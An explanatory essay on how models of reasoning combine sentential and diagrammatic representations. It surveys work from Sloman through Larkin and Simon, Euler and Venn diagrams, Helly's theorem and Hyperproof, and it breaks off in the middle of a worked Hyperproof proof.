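# Combining Logical and Analogical Representations in Models of Reasoning

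## What does it mean for a reasoning system to combine logical and analogical representations?

A person or computer program must represent information in some form before drawing conclusions from it. A representation is a structure with parts that stands for something and that the reasoner can store, inspect and change, such as a sentence, formula, map, diagram or ordered list. Modern logic has concentrated on sentences and formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001), the habit of identifying reasoning with sequences of sentences dates only from the twentieth century; before then, logicians and mathematicians accepted diagrams, including Euclid's, as a means of inference.

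Since about 1970, some logicians, psychologists and AI researchers have argued that a good model of reasoning needs both logical and analogical representations. "Logical" here means sentential, or made up of sentences and formulas. An analogical representation is a structure whose layout mirrors what it represents, as a map's does. The two kinds differ in format, which is separate from the information they carry, so a map and a paragraph of directions can describe the same route. A reasoning system that uses more than one format and passes information between them is called heterogeneous, or sometimes "hybrid".

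The philosopher Aaron Sloman set out the distinction for AI researchers in *Interactions between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence* (1971). He called the sentential kind "Fregean", after the logician Gottlob Frege, who analysed sentences as functions applied to arguments. In the phrase "the brother of the wife of Tom", "the wife of" applied to Tom gives a woman, and "the brother of" applied to her gives a man. Although the phrase contains Tom's name, Tom is not part of the man it refers to. The structure of the phrase reflects the steps by which you would find the man, and it need not resemble his own structure.

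Sloman's later paper, *Afterthoughts on Analogical Representations* (1975), describes analogical representations more exactly. If R is an analogical representation of T, then parts of R must stand for parts of T, and the properties and relations of R's parts must correspond in some way to those of T's parts. On a map, dots stand for towns, and distances between dots stand for distances between towns. R therefore does not need names for the relations. A map needs no label reading "north of", because placing one dot above another shows that relation.

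### Five people in order of height

Suppose a is the tallest of five people, followed by b, c, d and e. A program could store this as four statements in any order: c is taller than d; a is taller than b; d is taller than e; b is taller than c. It would also need the rule that if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z. The program could instead store the list (a b c d e), with the tallest first. The list doesn't contain the word "taller", but each name stands for a person and coming earlier stands for being taller, so both of Sloman's conditions hold.

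To find out from the statements whether b is taller than e, the program looks for one that begins with b, then one that begins with c, then one that begins with d, starting from the top each time. It finds them on the fourth, first and third tries, which makes eight readings. Then it applies the rule twice, first to get "b is taller than d" and then "b is taller than e". With the list, the program starts at the left and stops at whichever of the two names it meets first. It reads a, then b, and answers yes. If it also has to check that e is on the list, it reads all five names. It never uses the rule, because "earlier than" on a list already behaves the way "taller than" does among people.

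In 1971, Sloman compared an ordered list with an unordered set of statements covering every pair. For five people, that set has ten statements. A program using the set doesn't need a rule to infer the order of any pair, but it may have to read all ten statements to find the one it needs.

How the program stores its statements makes a large difference to the count, as Sloman conceded in 1975. Suppose each of the four statements carries pointers to the others that mention the same people. From b the program goes to "b is taller than c", follows a pointer to "c is taller than d", and follows another to "d is taller than e". That takes three readings and no searching. The chain of pointers now runs in order of height, so the program can use its store of sentences as an analogical representation. (A redundant statement such as "a is taller than d" would spoil the exact match, unless the program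 removed it or pointed to it in some other way.)

| How the program stores the order | Items stored | Work to answer "is b taller than e?" | Items to add for a sixth person between c and d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about neighbours, jumbled | 4, and the rule | 8 readings, 2 uses of the rule | 2 |
| Statements about every pair, jumbled | 10 | up to 10 readings | 5 |
| Statements about neighbours, linked by pointers | 4, and the pointers | 3 readings | 2, and new pointers |
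| Ordered list | 5 | 2 readings | 1 |

Sloman conceded that well-organised sentences can supply all the benefits of analogical representations. He denied that this makes analogical representations unnecessary, because he thought it showed that programmers can sometimes build them out of sentences. He added that storing a list in a computer's memory is not enough, since the program must also have procedures that exploit the list's order. So anyone who credits a system with an analogical representation needs to explain how the system uses the layout. Sloman's concession also leads to the strongest objection to the two-format view, which is that one format is enough.

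### What "analogical" does not mean

In 1975 Sloman published a list of misreadings of his 1971 paper. The row of five names is a counterexample to most of them. It is discrete and one-dimensional, so analogical representations need not be continuous or take the form of flat pictures. Some Fregean notation, such as fractions and integral signs, is itself two-dimensional. Analogical representations can also be stored in a digital computer and described by a grammar, as lists like this one can.

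An analogical representation can also be incomplete. A map that leaves out most of Britain's towns is still a map, and the height list does not rule out a sixth person. Users can agree to read a particular map or list as complete, but that is a separate convention, and they can adopt it for a set of sentences too. Sloman called the idea that analogical representations are "non-symbolic" unintelligible, because the only clear sense of "symbolic" he could find covers maps as well as sentences.

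A representation can also correspond only loosely to what it represents. A perspective drawing shows a three-dimensional room in two dimensions. Lines of equal length on the paper can stand for unequal lengths in the room, and "higher on the page" can mean higher up, further away or nearer, depending on whether the lines belong to a wall, the floor or the ceiling. The viewer has to work out which, sometimes with much effort.

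English uses both analogical and Fregean devices. "She shot him and kissed him" differs in meaning from "She kissed him and shot him" because the order of the verbs represents the order of the events, which is an analogical device. "She shot him after she kissed him" uses the word "after" to name the relation, which is a Fregean device. Sloman never claimed that the two kinds cover everything, and some devices are neither, such as a label in a computer program that only marks a place for another instruction to jump to.

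The distinction between logical and analogical representations seems worth keeping, even if a programmer can build either kind out of the other, because substitution affects them differently. In the sentence "My uncle is in the garden", you can replace "uncle" with "elephant" without changing the other words. If you replace the uncle with an elephant in a painting of the garden, other parts of the painting will usually have to change, because an elephant hides different things from view. Ludwig Wittgenstein and Sloman each tried to redefine one kind as a form of the other, and both gave up the attempt. Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* counted even a formula such as R(a,b) as a picture, with the relation between the two names standing for the relation between the two things. Sloman tried the reverse, treating pictures as function signs and argument signs.

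### Combining formats, and two things that sound similar

Suppose a program has the height list and the formula "everyone taller than d can reach the top shelf". The formula alone doesn't determine whether b can reach it, so the program reads from the list that b comes before d, writes this down as the sentence "b is taller than d", and applies the formula. The program can also use a sentence to update the list. Given "f is shorter than c and taller than d", it inserts f between c and d. A program that held both formats but never converted information from one to the other would not be heterogeneous.

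Neurosymbolic AI is different from combining logical and analogical representations, though the two can overlap. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes it as a family of methods that join data-driven learning, usually by neural networks, to reasoning over explicit symbols and rules. The best-known classification, by Henry Kautz, sorts such systems into six types by how they integrate the two components, regardless of the format of their representations.

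A neurosymbolic system can reason in a single format, as an example from *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) shows. A neural network takes a camera image of a mathematics department and outputs three probabilities: that someone is happy, that they have a coffee, and that they have a publication. The symbolic part is the sentence "if happy, then coffee or publication". The system adds up the probabilities of all the true/false combinations that satisfy this sentence. Of the eight combinations, only happy with no coffee and no publication breaks it. If the network's probabilities are, say, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the three are independent, the sentence is true with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.64. The input is a picture, but the system reasons only with the three numbers and the sentence, and nothing in them is laid out like the department. The program with the height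 list and the shelf formula, by contrast, is heterogeneous but has no neural network.

Reasoning by analogy is also different from using analogical representations, despite the similar name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines it as thinking that relies on a comparison between two objects or systems of objects. Its conclusions are usually inductive, meaning that the comparison supports them without making them certain. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, give the example of comparing electrons in a circuit to crowds in a subway tunnel. A narrow barrier reduces the flow of people, so a resistor should reduce the current. A program can do this kind of matching using only formulas, for instance by pairing Taller(Maria, Luisa) with Taller(Anna, Carla). Reading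 b's height relative to e off an ordered list, by contrast, involves no comparison between two domains, and the answer is certain if the list is correct.

### On paper and in the head

The word "diagram" can refer to an external diagram, drawn on paper or a screen, or to an internal one, a mental representation that has picture-like properties according to some theories. Psychologists have long disputed whether people have internal diagrams. Logicians who study diagrams nearly always mean external ones.

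Sloman held in 1971 that the difference does not affect whether an inference is good. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) stayed deliberately neutral on mental images, because diagrams can figure in correct reasoning even if they exist only on paper. Sloman also warned against trusting introspection. A program may treat part of its memory as a two-dimensional grid while the machine scatters the contents, and if the program could describe its own workings, it would report a grid. People who say that solving a problem is just like seeing a picture may be in the same position. For the same reason, an experiment in which a drawing on paper helps people is weak evidence that they have drawings in their heads.

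### Valid, sound and complete

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. Sloman extends this definition to representations in any format. Inferring one representation from others is valid if, under the agreed rules of interpretation, it must depict a situation correctly whenever all the others do. A proof system is sound if it proves only what follows from the premises, and complete if it proves everything that follows.

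Soundness and completeness apply to lists as well as to formulas. The rule "strike out any names", which can turn (a b c d e) into (b e), is sound because it never turns a true height list into a false one. It is also complete for this small subject, since every ordering that follows from the original list is that list with some names missing. The rule "strike out the last name" is sound but incomplete, because it can't produce (b e). The rule "swap two neighbours" is unsound. Logicians have proved soundness and completeness for much richer diagram systems.

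### Two kinds of plausibility

People who propose a model of reasoning often call it plausible, which can mean two things. A model is computationally plausible if a reasoner with limited time and memory could run it. In *Tractable Cognition*, Iris van Rooij (2003) starts from the premise that minds are physical systems with limited space and time, and examines the thesis that only functions such a system can feasibly compute can describe minds. Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, illustrates how quickly running time can grow. At 1,000 steps a second, a procedure that needs about 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n takes 12 days when n = 30 and 35 millennia when n = 50.

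The gap between the height list and the jumbled statements is much milder than this. For 1,000 people, one statement per pair comes to 499,500 statements, compared with a list of 1,000 names, which is wasteful but well within a computer's capacity. An argument for analogical representations may therefore show that they make a task quicker without showing that the task is feasible only with them. Intractability is also a poor reason to favor one side over the other. Van Rooij's paper points out that it affects neural-network and Bayesian theories as well as logical ones, and that an intractable theory may just be too general, covering inputs that no mind has to deal with.

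A model is cognitively plausible if it behaves as people do, within the limits that people have. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) traces some of people's systematic errors to limited time, memory and attention. A program that never makes a mistake about heights, however long the list, may therefore be a poor model of a person, even if it is an excellent program. Donvito and Lieto accordingly ask whether a model resembles people in its errors and running times, as well as in its overall accuracy. They also ask whether its internal mechanisms match those that a psychological theory proposes, since a model can reproduce human behaviour without explaining how people produce it.

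A match in timing can be misleading on its own. Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its developers estimated how long a person would take from the model's uncertainty about each choice, relying on Hick's law, which holds that people respond more slowly when the choice is more uncertain. This measure accounted for 87% of the variance in human response times, compared with 77% for specialised cognitive models. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that any model that perfectly reproduced people's choice probabilities would get the same result, whatever its internal process. The time Centaur itself takes depends on hardware and computing load, not on how hard a person finds the question. This objection seems right. In the height example, a model's match to human response times counts in its favour only if the number of steps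 it takes, such as reading names or applying the rule, predicts the delay.

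## Why would one kind of representation not be enough?

A reasoner that used only one format would never have to convert information between formats, so anyone who proposes using two has to say what the second is for. People who defend diagrams mostly argue that diagrams reduce the work needed for certain inferences. People who defend sentences point to facts that a sentence can state but a given type of diagram cannot show. Sloman's concession about well-organised sentences is therefore a much greater threat to the case for diagrams than to the case for sentences.

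### What a map makes easy

Sloman argued in 1971 that analogical representations give a search some order, because neighbouring representations tend to stand for neighbouring possibilities. The argument starts from everyday spatial problems. A dog, for example, may see food on the far side of a fence. Someone can plan its route on paper by drawing the fence, joining the dog to the food with a straight line, and bending that line sideways little by little until it clears the end of the fence. Each small bend stands for a small change in the route, and bending the line further stands for walking further out. A program that describes the route in sentences can swap names, add clauses or insert a "not", but no series of such edits moves the route gradually round the fence.

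The drawing can also keep a program from wasting time on impossible plans. In another of Sloman's problems, a movable plank has to end up across a ditch. If the program can only slide and turn the drawn plank, it will never consider a plan in which the plank stretches. A program that works with sentences can write "the plank is now twice as long", so it needs an extra rule to reject that. Sloman also suspected, but didn't prove, that pictures are less likely than descriptions to be nonsense. The phrase "the largest prime number" is grammatical but refers to nothing, while drawing an impossible object takes some ingenuity.

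A map saves work, too, by showing each place only once. From the dot for a town you can get at its distance and direction from every other town. For ten towns, a list that gives the distance and direction for each pair has 45 entries, and nine of them mention any one town. If a surveyor put one town in the wrong place, the map-maker corrects the map by moving one dot, while the keeper of the list has to rewrite nine entries. (A list of coordinates would need only one correction, but then the program has to calculate every distance it wants.)

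Sloman still didn't think that maps could replace sentences. He doubted that anyone could devise a single two-dimensional system for political, mechanical, musical and chemical facts, and it seemed to him that no analogical system could represent quantum physics. Sentences can cover all these subjects because their structure doesn't have to match the subject's. For the same reason, their structure does little to guide a program, so the program needs special search methods for each subject.

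### The cost of a pulley problem

Sloman gave examples but no measurements. Larkin and Simon (1987) provided some measurements in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They called two representations informationally equivalent if whatever you can infer from one you can also infer from the other. The two are computationally equivalent if each inference is also about as quick and easy in one as in the other. They divided reasoning into search, which finds the items a rule needs; recognition, which matches those items to the rule's conditions; and inference, which adds the conclusion.

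In their pulley problem, a rope runs over pulley A, with one weight on its left end and another on its right. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs up over pulley B, down and under pulley C, and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. The right-hand weight also hangs from pulley C by a short rope. The system is at rest, and the ropes and pulleys are weightless. If the left-hand weight is 1, what is the right-hand one?

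Finding the answer takes seven small inferences. The left side of the first rope carries 1, so the right side carries 1 too. Both sides pull down on pulley A, so the second rope carries 2 where it holds pulley A. It also carries 2 between pulleys B and C, and 2 on the far side of C. Those last two stretches together hold up pulley C, so the short rope beneath C carries 4. The right-hand weight hangs from that rope and the first one, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

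Larkin and Simon first wrote the problem as a list of 25 short statements, such as "the first weight hangs from rope p". Their imagined reader checks any new conclusions, then works through the list from the place where it last found something useful. Some rules require checking that something is absent, which takes many readings. To conclude that rope p carries all of the first weight, for example, the reader must go through all 25 statements to make sure that no other rope holds that weight. The seven inferences took 25, 7, 20, 19, 14, 22 and 31 readings, 138 in total.

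For the diagram version, Larkin and Simon labelled every item with its place in the drawing. The reader could take in everything at its current place at once, then move to a neighbouring place, of which there were never more than two. It could take a wrong turn at three of the seven steps, but each wrong turn failed immediately because it needed a number that was still missing. The rules of physics and the seven inferences were the same as before, so the whole saving came from searching less and not having to keep track of names.

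Their geometry problem shows a saving in recognition as well. Two lines cross between two parallel lines, and each meets both parallels. One of the crossing lines cuts in half the part of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two triangles this makes are congruent, meaning the same size and shape. The problem statement doesn't mention angles, yet the geometry rules needed to solve it are mostly about angles. Working from sentences, Larkin and Simon's program had to add 40 items, such as points, segments, angles and triangles, before the geometry rules could add the last five. It also had to search. Finding an item took about 24 readings on average, so a rule with ten conditions took about 240. If the program could find everything at one place together, and the ten conditions concerned one or two places, it needed only 24 or 48.

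Anyone who draws the figure sees the angles and triangles immediately. Larkin and Simon assumed, without measuring it, that a diagram and the human visual system supply these items "at essentially zero cost", and most of the saving in the geometry problem depends on that. The assumption is reasonable for people but need not hold for a program, which would have to compute the angles from the drawing. Sloman made this point in 1975, when he withdrew some of what he had written four years earlier. Seeing feels easy, he wrote, but it probably rests on millions of years of evolution and several years of learning, and his proposal that AI programs should solve problems by looking at diagrams might be "many years premature".

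People also have to learn to use diagrams. A chess expert sees at a glance that a column of the board is open, while a beginner sees only some empty squares. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon explain that a student who doesn't know how to infer physical conclusions from a diagram gains nothing from drawing one. Larkin and Simon attribute the advantages of diagrams entirely to computation, and a diagram need not contain more information than sentences describing the same thing.

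### Free rides, and what they cost

A diagram can show information that nobody deliberately put there. Economists plot supply and demand as two lines on a graph of price against quantity, and the lines cross at the market price. If the government taxes producers k dollars on each item, an economist only has to move the supply line up by k. The crossing point then slides up along the sloping demand line, which shows that the price rises by less than k and that people buy less.

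Inferences like this are known as free rides, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1995 paper by the logician Jon Barwise and Atsushi Shimojima. Shimojima (2002), in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*, works through an example with a table of printers and their functions. A circle means that the printer has the function, and a blank means that it doesn't. Suppose you know that printer A has functions F1 and F3 only, B has F3 and F4 only, and C has F1, F3 and F6 only. You enter these three facts:

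| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ○ | | ○ | | | |
| B | | | ○ | ○ | | |
| C | ○ | | ○ | | | ○ |

The F2 column is blank, so none of the three printers has F2. The F3 column is full, so all of them have F3. You can see both conclusions in the table without working them out from the three facts.

If you know only that exactly two printers have F1, you can't enter that fact in the table without also entering a lot more that you don't know. You have to put the two circles in particular rows, which specifies which two printers have F1. You also have to fill every other cell or leave it blank, and a blank counts as a claim too.

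Shimojima argues that the free ride and this inflexibility have the same origin. His full table has six printers and six functions, so its 36 cells can be filled in 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) ways, each corresponding to exactly one complete set of facts about the printers. So if some cells force a pattern elsewhere in the table, the corresponding facts force the corresponding conclusion, and you can read it off without a separate inference. But each filled-in table represents only one of these possibilities, so it can't express "Exactly two printers have F1", which is true in 15 × 2³⁰ (about 16 billion) of them.

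Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, call this property specificity. They credit the observation to the philosopher George Berkeley, who noticed that any triangle you draw has one particular shape, although the word "triangle" covers triangles of every shape. A system is fully specific if each diagram in it describes exactly one situation. Most real diagrams use conventions that loosen this, such as a question mark in a cell to mean "unknown". These conventions let a diagram cover several situations, but it may not be able to cover only the ones you want. With question marks in all six F1 cells, for instance, the table allows 64 combinations, but only 15 of them have exactly two circles. Writing "two of these" underneath would exclude the rest, but it would also add a sentence to the diagram.

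Stenning and Oberlander's later paper, *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995), proposes that specificity also has an advantage, because limiting abstraction makes diagrams easier to process. Their main example is the Euler diagram, in which each circle stands for a class, and one circle inside another means that everything in the inner class is also in the outer one. For the premises "All A are B" and "Some C are not B", one diagram shows circle A inside circle B. Another shows circles C and B overlapping, with the part of C outside B shaded to mark that something must be there. The two diagrams are then combined so that the B circles coincide and A and C overlap as much as the premises allow. Because A lies wholly inside B, it can't cut through the shaded part of C. Whatever is in that part is therefore a C that is not an A, so some C are not A.

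If the premises are "Some A are B" and "Some B are C", the method correctly gives no conclusion. Circle C cuts through the overlap of A and B, which is shaded for the first premise, and circle A cuts through the overlap of B and C, which is shaded for the second. You therefore can't tell which side of the cut the thing in either shaded region is on.

This works because of an unusual property of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises of this sort. Whenever a syllogism has a valid conclusion, its premises guarantee that some fully specified kind of individual exists, such as a C that is neither A nor B, and a region of the diagram represents that kind of individual. The shading also lets one drawing stand for several arrangements. "Some A are B" is true in four of the five ways that two circles can lie, so if each drawing stood for only one arrangement, two such premises would give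 16 pairs of drawings to check. Stenning and Oberlander say that their approach does not suit arguments with "or" in the premises, where no single region settles the question.

### Four examinations

With the printer table, a careful user could at least discover which details were accidental, by drawing the table again with the two circles in different rows. Some diagrams add a false detail that survives every redrawing. Lemon and Pratt (1997), in *Logical and Diagrammatic Reasoning*, give an example with four examination subjects: algebra, biology, chemistry and divinity. You know four things about the students:

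- some take algebra, biology and chemistry;
- some take algebra, biology and divinity;
- some take algebra, chemistry and divinity;
- some take biology, chemistry and divinity.

Suppose that for any three of four subjects, some student takes all three. It doesn't follow that anyone takes all four, because there might be just four students, each taking a different three. But if you draw the subjects as four circles, with each overlap standing for students who take those subjects, all four circles must share a region if every three of them do. The diagram would therefore show a student taking all four subjects, even if there is no such student.

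The reason is Helly's theorem. If every three regions in any collection of convex regions in the plane share a point, then all the regions share a point. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so circles and ellipses are convex but a crescent is not.

The proof for four convex regions A, B, C and D in the plane is short. Choose a point a in B, C and D, a point b in A, C and D, a point c in A, B and D, and a point d in A, B and C. If one of these points, say d, lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, then d is also in D, because D is convex and contains a, b and c. So d is in all four regions. Otherwise, the points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Say one diagonal runs from a to b and the other from c to d. Since a and b are both in C and D, so is the whole first diagonal. Likewise, the whole second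 diagonal is in A and B. The point where they cross is therefore in all four regions.

All four facts about the students are necessary. Arkoudas (2005), in *Diagrammatic and Symbolic Reasoning*, retells the problem with only three of them, omitting the one about algebra, biology and divinity, and circles can show those three correctly. In such a diagram, the circles for algebra, biology and divinity overlap in pairs but leave a gap in the middle, and a large circle for chemistry surrounds all three.

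Regions that bend avoid the limits set by Helly's theorem, but a different problem appears when there are more of them. Five dots on a sheet of paper cannot all be joined to one another by lines without some of the lines crossing. Lemon and Pratt apply this fact to sets. Suppose five sets have no members in common, and ten more sets, one for each pair of the five, each overlap only that pair and none of the other nine. Such sets can exist, but if each is drawn as a region in one piece, of any shape, some of the ten linking regions must overlap, and the diagram again shows something false. As far as Lemon and Pratt know, diagrams in the plane are safe from such errors for up to three convex regions or up to eight one-piece regions of any shape. In three dimensions, diagrams are safe for up to four convex regions.

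Lemon and Pratt remark that if people reasoned by drawing pictures like these in their heads, we would expect them to make mistakes like the false conclusion about the students. Psychologists can test this prediction, whatever one thinks of mental images.

A Venn diagram avoids this problem by drawing every possible overlap, including the one for all four subjects, and shading those that are empty. Shimojima notes that Venn diagrams offer many free rides without severe over-specificity. However, the shading is an arbitrary sign, and it conveys information that an Euler diagram conveys through its layout.

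Reasoning with Euler diagrams can also take more computation than using another representation, even when the diagrams can show the problem. Arkoudas reports Lemon's result that reasoning with them in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Other representations can handle the same subject in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem.

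### One device, three diagrams

In *Heterogeneous reasoning*, Barwise (1993) defended what he called homomorphic representations, which are much the same as Sloman's analogical ones, but argued against searching for a universal system of them that would avoid all these limits. One of his examples was hardware design. As Arkoudas retells it, electrical engineers use state diagrams to think about control, circuit diagrams to think about logic gates, and timing diagrams to think about time.

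An engineer can draw three diagrams of a lamp that goes on at one press of a button and off at the next. The state diagram has two circles, "on" and "off", with an arrow from each to the other. The circuit diagram shows a component that stores one bit, with a wire from its output back to its input. The timing diagram has one line for the button and another for the lamp, both running from left to right, and the lamp's line steps up or down each time the button's line rises. In the timing diagram, "further right" means "later". In the circuit diagram it usually means little, because the wiring depends on which parts are connected, not on where they are drawn. A page has only two dimensions, so once the timing diagram uses one for time, it has no room to show the wiring in the same way.

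An engineer who has all three diagrams still needs to say how they correspond, for example that the state "on" in one matches the raised line in another. Barwise concluded that useful systems would be heterogeneous and that language would have a special role in them.

Arkoudas also concludes that if no single type of diagram is enough, a general theory of reasoning with diagrams can't rely on any particular type and has to describe what reasoning with all of them has in common.

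### Could well-indexed sentences do it all?

Sloman's concession about well-organised sentences drew on the AI researcher Pat Hayes's point that it doesn't matter how a program stores neighbouring items as long as it can get from one to the next. Suppose a program has to store a picture as a grid of brightness values. It can use a two-dimensional array or thousands of formulas such as "the value at column 3, row 7 is 12". With a good index from positions to formulas, it can step to the next spot by adding one to the column number, as it would with the array.

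Larkin and Simon's concession about indexing greatly weakens their pulley result. They defined a sentential representation as a single sequence, and said that finding anything in it means reading through it unless someone adds an index. Their diagram was a list of the same statements, with labels for places instead of the names of the ropes and pulleys. Adding an index to the original list, from each rope to the statements that mention it, would eliminate most of the 138 readings. That count therefore measures the extra searching needed without an index, which matters to someone working from a page of prose but has very little bearing on computers.

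The geometry result holds up better, because an index can only lead to items already in the list, and the angles and triangles weren't in it. A person gets them by drawing the figure and looking at it, but a program has to compute them in either format unless it has something like visual perception.

Stenning and Oberlander think diagrams are easy to process because they limit abstraction, but they note that formulas can do this too, since one can design a logical language so restricted that it is fully specific. Lemon and Pratt take this further and propose to explain the efficiency of diagrams by matching each type to a restricted language of formulas, one without "or" or "if", for which logicians can prove that reasoning is fast. They conclude that spatial approaches to abstract reasoning have little to offer, except perhaps in the study of human performance. That seems too harsh on diagrams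 of things that are themselves spatial, since Lemon and Pratt's examples are all about sets.

Sloman also gave cases where an analogical representation hinders reasoning. Suppose you walk back and forth between rooms A and B, starting in A, and want to know where you are after 377 moves. A program that simulates the walk has to make all 377 moves. It is much quicker to notice that an odd number of moves always ends in B.

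His other case was the problem of the chessboard and the dominoes. Two diagonally opposite corners are missing from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each lying on two neighbouring squares. Moving dominoes around a picture of the board produces failed attempts but doesn't show that every attempt must fail. The proof instead uses a description of the board. Each domino covers one black square and one white one. The missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them all. Sloman now thought that general calls to use more analogical representations, including his own, were of little use, and that AI needed a detailed analysis of which problems become easier when a program simulates the situation.

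After these concessions, the argument for sentences is about what a format can express, while the argument for diagrams is about how much effort a format takes to use. A given type of diagram can't state that exactly two printers have F1, or show the four examinations without error, however well it is drawn. But some set of sentences can state whatever a map shows. A long enough table of coordinates describes the shore of a lake as closely as any map does, though it is much harder to read. The remaining claim for diagrams is that, for some tasks and for a reasoner with the right procedures, a representation laid out like its subject takes less effort to use.

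The objection tends to leave out the work of building the index. When a programmer adds links to an unordered set of formulas about people, the links have to follow some relation. Links that follow height help with questions about who is taller but not about who is older. Sloman complained in 1975 that, as far as he knew, no theorem-prover based on resolution, a standard method of automated proof, gave users enough access to build an index suited to their own subject. A programmer who does build one has to decide, as a map-maker does, which relations among the things represented should become relations among the stored items.

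## Can a proof that mixes diagrams and sentences be valid?

For most of the twentieth century, logicians thought that a diagram could help someone find a proof, but that the proof itself had to consist of sentences. The logician Neil Tennant restated this view in 1984, holding that a proof is a finite arrangement of sentences that a reader can inspect, so the reader can do without the diagram. Many logicians also thought that diagrams were misleading by nature. Euler circles seem to support this view, since they wrongly show a student taking all four examinations.

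Jon Barwise and his Stanford colleague John Etchemendy began to challenge this view in the late 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them the first logicians to investigate diagrammatic proofs in logic, and quotes their conclusion that inference systems that use text do not differ in principle from those that use diagrams. Their case depends on the definition of validity, which Sloman had already extended to representations in any format. The encyclopedia also notes that Frege and Charles Peirce, who independently created predicate logic, both used diagrammatic notations.

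A definition of validity that allows diagrams doesn't show that any useful system of diagrams satisfies it. To show that one does, someone had to choose a type of diagram, specify exactly which drawings are well formed and what each one means, list the permitted steps, and prove that the steps are sound.

### Venn diagrams with rules

Sun-Joo Shin's thesis, *Valid Reasoning and Visual Representation* (1991), notes that people had long used Venn diagrams to test syllogisms but had counted them only as tools for finding a real proof. Shin gave the diagrams a syntax, a semantics and rules of transformation, and proved that the resulting system, Venn-I, is sound and complete. She recalls in *Heterogeneous Reasoning and Its Logic* that she had joined Barwise and Etchemendy's project in the summer of 1989 as their first research assistant.

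In a diagram of this kind, shading marks a region as empty, and a cross marks a region as occupied. Two crosses joined by a line mean that at least one of their regions is occupied. Suppose that all artists are beekeepers and that some artists are cyclists. You draw three overlapping circles and shade the part of the artists' circle outside the beekeepers' circle. The area that artists and cyclists share has two parts, one inside the beekeepers' circle and one outside it, so you put a cross in each part and join them with a line. The cross outside the beekeepers' circle is in a shaded region, which is empty, so you may erase it. The remaining cross stands for someone who is an artist, a beekeeper and a cyclist. You then erase the artists' circle, and the diagram shows that some beekeepers are cyclists.

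Each of these steps turns one diagram into another, and you can check why each is sound. Erasing the outer cross is sound only because of the shading. Without the shading, erasing it would turn "here or there" into "here", which doesn't follow. Erasing a whole circle only discards information, so it is always sound.

Shin's completeness theorem covers conclusions that follow from a finite number of diagrams. In 1996 Eric Hammer and Norman Danner extended it to infinite collections in an eight-page proof. *A Brief Proof of the Full Completeness of Shin's Venn Diagram Proof* (Miller 2006) proves the same result in five lines by using the connections between diagrams and sentences. An argument of this sort can translate each diagram into a sentence of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", names and relations. In that logic, whatever follows from infinitely many sentences follows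 from finitely many of them, so Shin's theorem is enough.

Completeness covers only what a system can express, and Venn diagrams can't express much. Shin's stronger system, Venn-II, can also join whole diagrams with a line that means "or". According to *Equivalences in Euler-based diagram systems through normal forms*, Venn-II can express exactly what monadic first-order logic can. Predicates in that part of first-order logic apply to one thing at a time, such as "is an artist", so Venn-II can't state that every artist is taller than some beekeeper. Such extensions also make the drawings harder to read.

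Hammer (1994), in *Reasoning with Sentences and Diagrams*, went on to describe a formal system in which a proof can move from sentences to diagrams, from diagrams to sentences, or within either format. He proved that this system, too, is sound and complete. Combining a complete set of rules for sentences with a complete set for diagrams does not guarantee a complete mixed system. Without rules that lead from one format to the other, nobody could derive the sentence "some beekeepers are cyclists" from a diagram showing exactly that.

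The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such results removed the theoretical objections to using diagrams in proofs. This is true of objections to diagrams in general, but each soundness proof covers only one system. Euler circles are still unsound for four subjects, and Shin's and Hammer's results about other systems don't change that.

### Blocks on a board

Barwise and Etchemendy built their own mixed system into Hyperproof, a program for teaching logic that they published in 1994. One part of its window shows a chessboard with blocks on it, and another shows a list of first-order sentences. Each block is a small, medium or large cube, tetrahedron or dodecahedron. A student writes a proof by adding sentences and new versions of the board, and the program checks each step.

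The board can also show incomplete information, using symbols described in *Proof styles in multimodal reasoning* (Oberlander, Cox and Stenning, 1996). A small paper bag stands for a small block of unknown shape, so it covers three possibilities. A cylinder with a question mark stands for a block of unknown size and shape, so it covers nine. If a block's position is unknown, its symbol sits beside the board. These symbols reduce the specificity that forces ordinary drawings to show details that may be unknown.

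Hyperproof connects diagrams and sentences mainly through three rules. Observe lets the student infer a sentence from the diagram, and Apply lets the student add information from sentences to the diagram. Exhaust lets the student split a proof into cases, each with its own diagram, provided that together the cases cover every possibility. Merge and Inspect then extract what the cases have in common, Merge as a diagram and Inspect as a sentence.

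Here is a short proof that uses them. The board shows block a, which is small, to the left of block b, which is large. Both appear as paper bags, so their shapes are unknown. There are three sentences:

- If a is to the left of b, then a is not a dodecahedron.
- If a is a cube, then b is a tetrahedron.
- If a is a tetrahedron, then a and b have the same shape.

The task is to find the shape of b.

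| Step | Rule | What the student adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | Sentence: a is to the left of b |
| 2 | Ordinary logic, with the first premise | Sentence: a is not a dodecahedron |
| 3 | Assume | Board for case 1: a is a small cube |
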